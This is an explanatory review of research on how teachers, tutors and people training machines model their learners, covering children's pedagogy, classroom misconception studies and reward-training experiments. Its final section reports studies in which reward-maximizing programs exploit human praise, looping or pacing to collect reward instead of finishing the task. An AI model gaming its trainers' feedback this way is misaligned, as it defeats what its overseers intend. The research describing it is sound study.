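Alternatively, the children may have cared about their reputation. They knew that the teacher would return to see their points, so an underestimated child may have wanted to prove the teacher wrong, and an overestimated child may have wanted to avoid being found out. That explanation also requires children to keep track of what the teacher believes about them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they can do this, but weaker evidence that they do it to learn more effectively. The experimenter also made the teacher's mistake obvious, whereas a pupil in a classroom may not know that the teacher has misjudged them.

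Some teachers don't think about the learner at all, and children may notice this too. In another part of their 2025 study, Bass and colleagues showed 178 children two teachers commenting on drawings that the children couldn't see. One teacher gave three pupils identical advice, such as to color inside the lines, and the other gave each pupil different advice. When asked which teacher wasn't really thinking, 74% of the children chose the one who repeated the advice, and 70% preferred to learn from the other. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores were better at spotting the repetitive teacher, even after the researchers controlled for age. But varied advice is only a cue that a teacher is thinking, since all three pupils could have needed the same correction.

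### Children as teachers

Children also consider the learner when they teach. According to Stanford News (2019), a team led by the psychologist Hyowon Gweon let five- to seven-year-olds explore two toys and then decide which one to teach to someone else. The children tended to choose the toy that would be rewarding for the learner and hard to work out alone. This is a more complex rule than teaching the more exciting toy, but it avoids wasting the lesson on a toy the learner could soon have figured out.

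Children also adjust how much effort they put into a lesson. In *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, Gweon, Chu and Schulz gave children a toy whose workings were ambiguous, so demonstrating it clearly took extra effort. Children made that effort only when the learner wanted to know how the toy worked. In *From Exploration to Instruction*, Gweon and Schulz (2019) later studied 98 children aged four to six and found that they adjusted their demonstrations to the observer's competence as well as the observer's goal.

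Choosing an example to correct a particular false belief is harder. Suppose red blocks make a machine work, but one learner thinks it needs square blocks and another thinks it needs round ones. The first learner should see a red block that isn't square, and the second a red block that isn't round. Bass and colleagues report that preschoolers in an earlier study could choose the right evidence for each learner. A teacher faces the same problem when choosing a pair of decimals for a pupil with a known misconception.

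In *I know what you need to know*, Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues measured how this ability relates to mentalizing in 61 preschoolers, about four years old on average. In one task, a child knew that the made-up word "dax" meant "fork" and had to teach it without saying what it meant, using pictures of a white fork, a white spoon and a black fork. A learner who sees only that the white fork is a dax can't tell whether "dax" means "fork", "white" or "white fork", so a good teacher also shows that the black fork is a dax and the white spoon isn't.

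Children who better understood false beliefs needed fewer prompts to provide all the evidence. This remained true after the researchers controlled for age and scores on a test of number understanding, which makes general cognitive development a less likely explanation. The same project produced the tentative evidence that practice at teaching improves theory of mind. For that part, the researchers randomly assigned 40 children who did poorly on the false-belief test to six weeks of teaching practice or to a control group.

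The task made one part of teaching much easier, because the learner listed the possible meanings before the child began and mentioned the remaining ones whenever the child's evidence was incomplete. The adults who taught the block machine had no such help, and their examples often failed to rule out ideas that learners had. The children's success shows that they can choose suitable evidence when they know the possible meanings, but not that they could have guessed those meanings themselves.

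### Natural pedagogy and its critics

Children's readiness to learn from teachers has two main explanations. Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy is that infants are born ready to treat signals such as eye contact, pointing and the tone adults use with babies as signs that someone is about to convey something important and general. The inferential view is that children reason about why a knowledgeable and helpful person would have acted that way. Eye contact is then useful evidence of the person's purpose, but other evidence can outweigh it.

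Many findings fit both explanations. Zsoldos and Király describe experiments in which an adult turns on a lamp with their head. Children are more likely to copy this odd method if the adult addresses them while doing it. Being addressed may have marked the method as worth learning, or the children may have reasoned that nobody would show them such an awkward action without a purpose.

The experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues distinguish better between the two explanations. Children whose lesson was interrupted received all the usual signals but still explored widely. Children who overheard another child's lesson explored less, even though nobody was addressing them. These results favor the inferential view for preschoolers. They don't refute natural pedagogy, which is mainly a theory about infants, because older children could have learned when to look beyond the signals.

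József Topál and colleagues published the best-known evidence from infants in *Science* in 2008. They used a classic task in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Ten-month-olds often keep searching the original place. They made this mistake 81% of the time when the adult communicated with them while hiding the toy, but only 41% of the time when the adult did not. Topál and colleagues concluded that infants had mistaken the game for a lesson about where the toy belongs.

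John Spencer and colleagues replied in 2009 that the adult's face and voice may have distracted the infants from the hiding places, and showed with a computer simulation that distraction could produce the same results. Infants also made errors 41% of the time without any communication, which suggests that something else makes the task difficult for them.

Later tests of related predictions have not supported the theory. Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues reported in 2018 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze with or without signals that the adult was communicating, although under the theory they should have needed the signals. In 2019, Priya Silverstein and colleagues described two failed attempts to reproduce a finding that communication changes what nine-month-olds remember about an object. The infants did look more at the adult's face when the adult communicated, which is what one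 would expect if the signals direct infants' attention but don't lead them to expect a particular kind of knowledge.

The evidence from two-year-olds is mixed. One study found that they were more likely to pass on an action if an adult had taught it to them, which suggested that they treat taught information as special. *Two-year-old children preferentially transmit simple actions but not pedagogically demonstrated actions* (2020) also varied the difficulty of the actions. In its first experiment, toddlers preferred to pass on a simple action that nobody had taught them over a more complicated one that an adult had taught them. Teaching may still influence which actions toddlers pass on, but sometimes less than how easy the actions are to perform.

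David Lancy and other anthropologists object more broadly that adults in many small-scale societies seldom set out to teach, and that children there learn mostly by watching and joining in. If so, a special readiness for lessons can't explain most of what children have learned over human history. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as teaching. Csibra and Gergely count a brief pointing gesture or demonstration, which an anthropologist looking for deliberate instruction might ignore. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* examined recordings of one-year-olds among the Aka of Central Africa and did find people teaching them.

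Gweon and Asaba note that children explore a toy less after a demonstration even in cultures where explicit teaching is rare. Their evidence is a study by Laura Shneidman and colleagues of two-year-olds in the United States and in Yucatec Maya communities in Mexico. In both places, toddlers explored less after a full demonstration than after an interrupted one, so they don't seem to need much experience of lessons to infer that a full demonstration leaves little to discover. The Mayan toddlers also explored less after an apparently accidental demonstration than after none, but the American toddlers did not. Children who learn mainly by watching may have good reason to treat anything an adult does as worth copying, even when the adult isn't trying to teach.

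## Observations of tutors and classrooms

Tutors who sit beside a pupil can ask questions and watch the pupil work, so they ought to form much better models of the learner than the teachers of the block machine did.

### Tutors who assumed that pupils understood

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, studied 11 biology and nursing undergraduates who tutored eighth-graders on the circulatory system. Each tutor taught one pupil however they liked. With a second pupil, they could only prompt the pupil to explain more, without giving any information about the subject. Twice in each session, the pupil drew and explained the path of blood through the body, while the tutor drew and explained what they thought the pupil understood. Equipment failures left 15 usable sessions.

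The pupils missed 46% of the 38 correct pieces of knowledge on the researchers' list, and the tutors recognized 63% of these gaps. But the tutors noticed only 7% of the false ideas that pupils expressed, and none when they taught in their own way.

The researchers also sorted the drawings into seven common models of the circulatory system, such as a single loop. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

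| Pupil's model | Times a pupil had it | Times the tutor identified it |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate one | 17 | 14 |
| Any other | 13 | 2 |

The tutors were therefore right 16 times out of 30. Someone who had never met the pupils and assumed they all had the most accurate model would have been right 17 times. The tutors who taught in their own way assumed this every time. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tutors seem to assume pupils know what they have just heard.

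Tutors did somewhat better when they could only prompt. They recognized 70% of the gaps and 13% of the false ideas, compared with 54% of the gaps when they taught freely. Pupils probably reveal more when they explain more. But the prompting session always came second, when the tutors had already practiced judging a pupil and knew they would have to do it again.

Chi, Siler and Jeong published a fuller analysis in 2004. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) reports that the analysis found tutors overestimated how much pupils correctly understood and underestimated how much they misunderstood. Chi and her coauthors thought the tutors started from their own understanding when they judged the pupil's, which is close to the curse of knowledge.

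These tutors were beginners, so Herppich and colleagues compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 biology students. The two groups had about the same knowledge of the circulatory system. Each person tutored one seventh-grader, and the researchers scored drawings from 0 to 11, where 10 or 11 meant a correct model.

| Average score | Halfway through | At the end |
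|---|---|---|
| Teachers' pupils | 6.10 | 8.05 |
| What the teachers thought | 8.29 | 10.00 |
| Students' pupils | 6.88 | 7.84 |
| What the students thought | 7.92 | 10.12 |

By the end, both groups typically believed that their pupils had a correct model, though many didn't. The teachers were no more accurate than the students overall. Both groups thought their judgments had improved during the session, but the students' judgments had become worse. Experience did help teachers judge their own accuracy, since those who rated their judgments as more accurate tended to be more accurate, while the students' ratings had no relation to their accuracy. A later analysis of the same pairs found that teachers were better than students at judging how many concepts a pupil knew, but not at describing the pupil's overall model.

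One-to-one tutoring nevertheless works well. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues consider three possible reasons: what the tutor does, what the pupil does, and how the two interact. A pupil who explains aloud where blood goes after leaving the lungs may learn from doing so, even if the tutor misinterprets the explanation. The success of tutoring is therefore weak evidence that tutors understand their pupils.

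### Teaching from a set sequence

Tutors may also miss misconceptions because they aren't looking for them. In a 1987 study, Putnam observed six experienced teachers as each tutored five simulated pupils and one real one in adding whole numbers. The teachers worked through what Putnam called a curriculum script, a loosely ordered set of skills and activities for teaching them. They did not diagnose a pupil's mistakes and then correct them, which was the idea of tutoring Putnam had started with.

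*What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn's review of research on tutoring by adults, reports that this pattern is common. Tutors use a pupil's performance mainly to decide how fast to go, and typically move to the next type of problem after two or three correct answers. The pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger could meet that standard on the three pairs the decimals teacher used.

A script can teach well, since its author may have included examples that correct common mistakes, but it can only deal with mistakes that someone anticipated.

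Tutors could make up for this by asking questions, but VanLehn finds that they rarely ask ones that would expose a particular misconception. They often ask "Do you understand?" instead. The answer is not very informative, because the students who most need help are often the worst at noticing that they need it. In a 1989 experiment in which students studied worked examples, 54% of good learners' comments on their own understanding were positive, compared with 85% of poor learners'. If a tutor had one student of each kind and both commented equally often, the probability that a claim to understand came from the poor learner would be 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.54), or 61%.

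Pupils also volunteer little. By VanLehn's count, medical students initiated only about 3.3 substantial questions or other contributions an hour during 28 hours of typed tutoring. They were preparing for an important course, so they probably weren't just uninterested. The laboratory experiments in which learners gave useful feedback may therefore overstate how much a teacher can learn by waiting for pupils to volunteer it.

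### How accurately teachers judge achievement

Classroom teachers see their pupils for months, and their judgments of achievement are fairly good by one measure. Researchers usually correlate teachers' ratings of their pupils with the pupils' test scores. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the scores, and 0 means they have no such relationship. In 2012, Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, combined 122 studies, including those 75, and found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.65 after correcting for unreliability in both the tests and the ratings. The results varied considerably from study to study.

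A teacher whose predictions correlate highly with pupils' scores may still misjudge how much the pupils can do. Suppose five pupils score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and their teacher predicts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the teacher has overestimated everyone by 20 points and may teach the whole class material that is too hard. *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments* (Urhahne and Wijnia, 2021) covers 40 years of research and concludes that teachers tend to overestimate achievement on standardized tests.

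Even a teacher who predicts every score exactly may not know what any pupil believes. Of the five true statements about decimals in the table near the start, a pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger agrees with three, and so does a pupil who thinks a decimal in hundredths is always larger than one in thousandths. A teacher who predicts three out of five for both makes no error of rank or level. But the two pupils need different examples, and the teacher cannot choose those examples from the scores.

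This may be why accurate judgments don't reliably lead to better learning. *Should teachers be accurate or (overly) positive?* (Förster, Humberg and colleagues, 2021) compared the reading progress of 2,880 pupils with the judgments of 145 teachers. It found no evidence that pupils learned more when a teacher judged them accurately or overestimated them. In reading comprehension, pupils made more progress the higher the teacher's judgment was, whether or not it was correct. High expectations could have encouraged these pupils, or the teachers may have noticed promise that the tests missed. The result counts against the idea that any accurate knowledge of a learner improves teaching. Teachers may still need to know about particular mistakes, which the study didn't test because the teachers were judging overall performance.

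### Knowing the science and knowing the mistakes

A large American study tested that narrower idea by measuring teachers' knowledge question by question. Sadler and Sonnert (2016) describe it in *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers that draws on a 2013 paper by Sadler and colleagues, *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning*. The study covered 181 middle school physical science teachers and 9,556 of their pupils. The pupils answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions at the start, middle and end of the school year. The teachers answered the questions too, and for each one picked the wrong answer they thought pupils would choose most often.

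On 12 of the questions, at least half of the pupils who were wrong chose the same wrong answer. One of these asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17% of pupils chose the correct answer, that the wax turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

The teachers answered 82.5% of these 12 questions correctly but identified the popular wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Even that figure probably overstates how well they knew their students' mistakes, because the sample questions have four wrong answers each, and a teacher guessing among them would pick the popular one a quarter of the time.

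Sadler and Sonnert then related the teachers' knowledge to how much pupils improved over the year. The gains in the table are in standard deviations of the pupils' scores on the first test.

| What the teacher knew about the question | Questions without a popular wrong answer | Questions with one |
|---|---|---|
| Not the correct answer | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The correct answer only | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| The correct answer and the popular wrong one | – | 0.56 |

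A teacher who knew the science was enough when pupils had no shared misconception, but when they had one, the teacher's knowledge of the science added almost nothing unless the teacher also knew the misconception. This is what one would expect if teachers can fill a gap by explaining the subject but need a learner model to correct a false belief.

The teachers were volunteers, and about two-thirds of those who first signed up dropped out, so they may not have been typical. More seriously, good teachers might just happen to know about misconceptions. Years of teaching experience did not explain the result. Knowledge also did not seem to carry over between topics, so a teacher who understood pupils' ideas about electrical circuits was not especially effective at teaching chemical reactions. A general talent for teaching should have helped with both. But teachers might know more about pupils'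 mistakes in the topics they enjoy most, and might also prepare those lessons better.

About a quarter of the pupils did poorly on four reading and mathematics questions in the same test. These pupils made no significant progress on the questions with a popular wrong answer, whatever their teacher knew. They may have misread the questions or not tried very hard. It may also be that a teacher's knowledge of a misconception helps only pupils who can follow the argument against it.

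A follow-up in high school biology, *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, found a similar pattern with 2,749 students and 29 questions. On questions with strong misconceptions, students gained roughly twice as much if their teacher was generally good at predicting the popular wrong answers as well as answering correctly. Skill at predicting wrong answers made no difference on the other questions. The biology study also treated the strength of a misconception as a matter of degree, and knowing the wrong answer helped more when more of the mistaken students chose it. This makes the middle school result less likely to be an accident of how the researchers divided the questions. But neither study included lesson observations, so it is unknown whether the better-informed teachers used different examples.

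### When expertise gets in the way

In the middle school study, teachers who didn't know the science rarely knew their students' misconception either, and most chose it as their own answer. Some knowledge of the subject therefore seems necessary for a good learner model, but more advanced knowledge can make the model worse.

A pupil who is told that three tickets and a five-dollar snack cost 26 dollars could find the price of a ticket by subtracting 5 from 26 and dividing by 3, without writing any algebra. The same problem as an equation is 3x + 5 = 26. Nathan (2004) reports that 76% of 67 teachers thought equations would be easiest for beginning algebra students. Equations were the hardest, even though the researchers had matched them to the problems in words. The teachers described equations as "familiar" and "straightforward", which is true for people who have used them for years.

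Nathan and Petrosino (2003) call this the expert blind spot. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, they asked 48 trainee secondary teachers to judge how difficult algebra problems would be. Those with more advanced mathematical training were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve problems in words. In an earlier paper, *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development*, Nathan and Koedinger found that high school teachers predicted students' performance least accurately and middle school teachers most accurately.

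These groups differ in more than mathematical training, since high school teachers work with older students, who have had more practice with equations. Nathan and Koedinger also point to textbooks, which tend to put equations first and so make that order seem natural. The studies show that a teacher's qualifications in a subject are a poor guide to how well the teacher understands beginners, but they can't establish that studying more mathematics causes the blind spot, because they all compare people who chose to study different amounts of it.

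Teachers can also go wrong by giving help that the learner no longer needs. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help suited to beginners can hinder more advanced learners. The standard case is the worked example, in which the teacher writes out every step of a solution. Someone new to algebra usually learns more by studying a few worked examples than by struggling to solve equations on their own. But a student who can already solve 3x + 5 = 26 has to read steps they don't need and reconcile them with their own method, and would learn more from solving a new problem.

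Tutors normally reduce their help as a pupil improves, and VanLehn reports that they can often tell within minutes how much help a pupil needs. Here too they are judging the pupil's overall level, which they seem to do better than judging particular beliefs. But novice tutors sometimes prompt so much that pupils make fewer errors and also learn less. The errors they prevent might have shown them what the pupils misunderstood.

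The effect makes it harder to tell when a classroom teacher has a wrong model of a learner. A teacher who gives an advanced pupil a full worked example may have underestimated that pupil, or may know that the pupil is bored but have a dozen others who need the example.

### Giving teachers better information

If wrong learner models cause poor teaching, correcting the models should improve it. VanLehn describes several experiments that tried this with tutors, with mixed results. When researchers told tutors which correct ideas a pupil had not yet mastered, the tutors taught differently and their pupils learned more. But in an earlier experiment by Sleeman and colleagues, detailed information about pupils' misconceptions typically changed neither how tutors taught nor how much pupils learned. Tutors who worked with the same pupil for a long time were also no more effective than tutors who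 kept changing pupils.

The last result is easy to explain if tutors don't diagnose misconceptions however long they have. But if the main problem is that tutors don't know what the learner thinks, it is harder to explain why they didn't use a diagnosis they were given. Perhaps they didn't know what to do with it. A tutor can know that a pupil pictures the circulatory system as a single loop without knowing which question would make the pupil doubt it. A classroom teacher has weeks to find a good demonstration, while a tutor has to think of one on the spot. This might explain why knowledge of misconceptions went with larger gains in the middle school study but did not help these tutors. Or the classroom gains may have had some other cause.

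Cognitively Guided Instruction is a program that gives teachers time to learn how pupils think. In a trial published in 1989, researchers randomly assigned 20 first-grade teachers to a month-long workshop on how children develop methods for addition and subtraction problems, and 20 others to a control group. The workshop did not prescribe a way of teaching. The trained teachers later spent more time than the control group on problem solving and less on number facts such as 7 + 5 = 12. They also listened to pupils' methods more and knew more about how individual pupils solved problems. Their pupils did better at problem solving and knew more number facts.

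The extra practice could explain the improvement in problem solving, but it less easily explains the improvement in number facts, because the trained teachers spent less time on those. The trial is therefore some of the best evidence that learning about pupils' thinking can improve teaching. But the workshop also changed what teachers believed about teaching and what they did in class, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from more accurate learner models.

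Training teachers only in their subject has been less successful. Kramer et al. (2024) report that training middle school teachers in the science topics they were about to teach had no effect on how much their pupils learned. Their research center had found the same with a different curriculum. In both cases, redesigning the lessons according to principles from cognitive science had a small positive effect, so the pupils' learning could be improved. The lack of effect from training fits the middle school study, in which most teachers already knew most of the science. Training may help teachers who don't know the answers much more than those who do.

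### Why it is hard to divide the blame

The middle school figures allow a rough estimate of how much less students learn when teachers have wrong models of them. The average gain on misconception questions over the year was about 0.46, weighting the gains for the three groups by how often teachers fell into each. If every teacher had known both the correct answer and the popular wrong one, and all students had made the gains seen in that group, the average would have been 0.56, about a fifth higher.

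This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the teachers who picked the popular wrong answer were probably guessing, which would make the benefit of really knowing it look too small. But teachers who know about misconceptions may also have smaller classes, better textbooks or more time for discussion. A teacher who spends more time on discussion hears more of pupils' mistakes, and the pupils get more practice in explaining their ideas. Pupils of teachers who know about misconceptions would then gain more even if the teachers never used that knowledge.

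Similar behavior can also have different causes, which an observer may not be able to tell apart. Suppose a teacher moves on to adding decimals while a third of the class still thinks that 4.63 is larger than 4.8. The teacher may believe that everyone understands. Or the teacher may know about the problem but move on because there is no time left for it, because the curriculum sets a topic for each week, or because the school rewards teachers for covering the whole syllabus.

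Asking the teacher to predict the pupils' answers can separate some of these causes. A teacher with a wrong learner model will predict that the pupils get 4.63 and 4.8 right, while a teacher under pressure will predict the mistake and move on anyway. Tutors in the tutoring studies did something similar when they drew what their pupils understood. They had only one pupil each and no class to control, but they still overestimated what the pupil knew. Large classes therefore can't be the only reason teachers have wrong learner models, though tracking 25 pupils is surely harder than tracking one.

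Even a perfect experiment might not yield a single figure for how much of poor teaching comes from wrong learner models, because the causes can depend on one another. Suppose that a teacher who knows pupils' mistakes needs extra time to correct them, and that a teacher who doesn't know them gains nothing from extra time. The average gains might be:

| | Too little time | Enough time |
|---|---|---|
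| Teacher doesn't know the mistakes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Teacher knows the mistakes | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Training teachers to recognize pupils' mistakes would triple the gains in a school with enough time, but it would achieve nothing in a school with too little, where teachers' ignorance of their pupils would seem harmless. In a school that lacks both time and training, the two causes jointly produce the 0.4 shortfall in gains, so it is impossible to calculate what share is due to the teacher's wrong picture of the pupils.

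## Experiments with people training machines by reward and demonstration

A failed lesson is easier to explain when the pupil is a machine. The experimenter wrote the program, so they know exactly how it learns and can check whether the lesson would have worked on a different kind of learner. In a classroom, an observer can rarely tell whether the teacher misjudged the pupils or just ran out of time.

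Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives rewards or penalties as numbers, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With a discount of 0.9 a step, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The program judges an action by:

Value = reward now + 0.9 × reward one step later + 0.81 × reward two steps later + …

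This assumes that the program makes the best choices it can from then on. The rewards can be points in a game, or they can come from a person who watches the program and praises or scolds it. Developers also train language models on people's judgments, but most of the learners in this section are far simpler.

### Reward as pay and reward as a message

Suppose a dog takes a step towards the house and its owner gives it a biscuit. The biscuit could be an incentive to repeat the step, or a message that the step was right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues wrote programs for two learners, one for each interpretation. The reward-maximizing learner collects as much reward as it can, using the formula above. The message-reading learner, which they call "action-signaling", treats rewards as evidence about what the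 teacher wants and uses Bayes' rule to infer which plan the teacher has in mind. A plan states the right action for every place the learner could be.

If the task is to press one lever once, the two learners behave identically. They can behave differently when the task takes several steps. Suppose a learner is two steps from a goal, and the teacher gives +1 for each correct step and nothing for a step back. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and then the lesson is over. But the learner could instead step forward, step back, and step forward again, for as long as it likes. That earns a reward on every other step:

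1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 5.3

A reward-maximizing learner will therefore pace back and forth and never arrive. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle.

The table shows two ways for the teacher to fix it.

| Feedback | Walk straight to the goal | Pace forever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each correct step, 0 for stepping back | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| +1 for each correct step, −1 for stepping back | 1.9 | 0.5 |
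| +1 for reaching the goal, 0 for anything else | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty can be smaller than 1. A learner one step from the goal earns 1 by finishing. If it steps back and then walks to the goal, it earns 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.71 removes the incentive to step back. A bigger reward for reaching the goal would also work, but it would have to be more than 4.7 times the reward for the first step. A less patient learner, with a discount factor below about 0.62 per step, would walk straight to the goal under the original feedback.

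The message-reading learner learns correctly from the original feedback. Suppose it expects the teacher to reward nine in ten right steps and one in ten wrong ones, and starts 50% sure that stepping back is right. One unrewarded step back lowers that to 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%.

### Training virtual dogs

If people think of rewards as something for the learner to accumulate, they should avoid creating such loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), and the 2019 paper reanalyzed those two experiments and added several more.

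Each dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. It had to stay off the other four tiles, which were a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step. They responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

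A dog could have exploited these responses by going most of the way to the house, cutting back through the garden to the start, and setting off again. One trip around this loop earned 1.20 on average, even after the punishments for entering the garden. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one profitable loop. For the loops through the garden, the researchers relied on people's opinions of what a dog would like. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

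Not everyone gave the feedback that the theory predicts. One group of 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Their feedback is good evidence against the idea that people intend rewards as something for the learner to accumulate, because a dog could keep gaining reward just by walking up and down the path. But the dog couldn't learn from this feedback which step is right.

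Putting treats and shocks on the same scale as praise and scolding might have confused people, because treats and shocks seem more like incentives, while praise and scolding seem more like messages. So another 80 people used either a purely physical scale, with a tap and a rub in the middle, or a purely verbal one. The change made almost no difference. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created loops, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

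These people never saw a dog exploit their rewards, and they might have withdrawn the rewards as a dog improved. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog, whose progress the experimenters had scripted, for eight "days". On the last day it walked the loop through the garden. People's responses to that walk added up to +0.67 on average, though 13 of the 37 gave no net reward for it. Another 41 people saw seven days of perfect performance before the dog walked the loop, and their responses averaged +0.19, not significantly different from zero.

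Of all the evidence, this weaning best fits the idea that people use rewards as incentives, since an owner who wanted to remove an incentive would also cut back on treats. Ho and colleagues reply that such an owner could have cut back much sooner. Even after all those perfect days, people still gave an average reward of 0.43 for each correct step on the way to the house.

### When the learner exploits the teacher

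In the last three experiments, the learners were programs that actually learned. Each experiment had 180 people, and each person trained one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps. Four programs were reward-maximizing and two were message-reading. The reward-maximizing programs differed in whether they planned ahead or learned by trial and error, and in how much reward they expected from places they hadn't tried.

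The researchers first checked that the task was possible. A simulated teacher gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six programs learned the task from this teacher.

People did not do as well. They taught all the programs to stay on the path, but only the message-reading ones reliably learned to go into the house. The others stayed outside and collected rewards. The same thing happened when the dog never made random moves, and when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

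People generally kept giving rewards while the program exploited them. They reduced their rewards for correct steps no more when a program maximized reward than when it treated rewards as messages. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting rewards. In general, the better a program was at maximizing reward, the less successfully people trained it.

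This is unusually clear evidence that a mismatch between the teacher's model and the learner does harm, because much the same teaching succeeded with one kind of learner and failed with another. The feedback was sensible for a learner who tries to work out what the teacher means. The teachers had plenty of chances to see that they were training a different kind of learner, so watching a learner fail is evidently not always enough to correct a teacher's model of it.

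The experiments don't explain why people persisted. They may not have noticed that their praise was causing the problem, or they may have noticed but not known what else to do. Nobody told them how the program learned, and some might have changed their approach if they had known.

The learners also differed from real dogs. A real dog gets tired, may want to go indoors anyway, and probably doesn't plan far enough ahead to exploit a long loop. Ho and colleagues deliberately gave the learners no motive except the teacher's feedback. Praising every good step could therefore work well on most of the animals and children that people teach, and fail only on a learner that pursues reward more single-mindedly than they do.

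### Why people might expect learners to read messages

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that feedback usually works better as information than as reward. In one of their examples, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room. But if she concludes from his praise that sharing is worthwhile, she may continue without him, and may also work out that she should make sure the other child enjoys the toy.

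Teaching is also harder when the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to peck a button and gives it food for each step towards the button. The pigeon can then get more food by stepping away and coming back. The trainer can punish steps away, but must also watch for any other detours, and the number of possible detours grows with the length of the task.

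Human learners seem to treat praise as a message. In experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they believed the teacher didn't know their ability. They did the reverse when they believed the teacher did know it, presumably because praise from someone who knows you can suggest low expectations. If they had simply liked praise, they would have preferred it in both cases.

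People used to such learners may expect the same of machines. *Social is special* cites a 2001 study by Isbell and colleagues as an early example of the result. Machines that people trained by reward often unlearned what they had been taught, or picked up unintended behavior that their trainers didn't notice.

### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people demonstrating a task to teach it with people who were only doing it. The paper's model uses Shafto and colleagues' equation for the teacher, but the teacher chooses a route instead of an example. The teacher considers how someone just doing the task would move, works out what an observer would conclude from each route, and favors routes that would lead the observer to the right conclusion.

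Suppose there is one goal up and to the left of the starting point and another up and to the right. Someone heading for the left goal begins by going left 45% of the time, up 45% of the time, and right by mistake 10% of the time. For someone heading for the right goal, the percentages for left and right are swapped. A first step up is equally likely for either goal, so it tells an observer nothing about which one the person is heading for. A first step to the left makes the observer 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, sure of the left goal. Going left first and going up first are equally short ways to reach the left goal, so the choice matters only to someone who wants the observer to recognize the goal, and that person should go left first.

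In the first experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal (the doing group) and others for how well a partner did after seeing their route (the showing group). For two of the goals, the showing group took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group had little to gain from this, because arriving would have made the goal clear anyway. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

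There was more to teach in the second experiment, because orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away two points. The 58 participants knew which were which. Those doing the task took an efficient route to the end. Those demonstrating it wandered over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used plain ones, and sometimes stepped back and forth between two safe colors. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

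The researchers then gave both sets of routes to an inverse reinforcement learning program, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The program was built on the assumption that everyone was just doing the task. This was false for the people who were showing, but the program inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from their routes than from those of the people who were just doing the task.

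The program was as wrong about its teachers as the reward-maximizing dogs were, but the mistake did no harm. A person who walks on purple gives evidence that purple is safe, whether or not they mean to. But praise for a step towards the house supports the right behavior only if the learner treats it as a message. A program that copied routes without inferring their purpose might also have had trouble with demonstrations, because it would have copied the detours.

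### What people notice when a robot learns

The people in the dog experiments could only reward and punish, which may be why they used rewards and punishments to send messages. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) let people say what help they would rather give. Thirty-four people watched videos of two simulated robots. One was learning to clean up dirt and reach an exit without breaking vases, and the other was an arm learning to push a box of medication across a table. Each person saw clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training and wrote after each clip how they would help the robot learn, giving 204 answers in total.

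Some people would have praised or corrected the robot, or shown it what to do. Others wanted to tell it facts, for example to "provide a map with dirty area and furniture". The cleaning robot couldn't have used a map, because it stored a number for each action in each situation and changed a number only after trying that action. Other people would have given the robot a new sensor or made the task easier ("i wouldnt have that many vases") instead of trying to teach it. Some would have let it keep working.

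These answers suggest that many people imagine a learner who can be told things, and that they can't teach such a learner well with a reward button. But the participants never had to carry out their ideas, and people don't always teach as they say they would. One researcher did the main sorting of the answers, though colleagues reviewed it.

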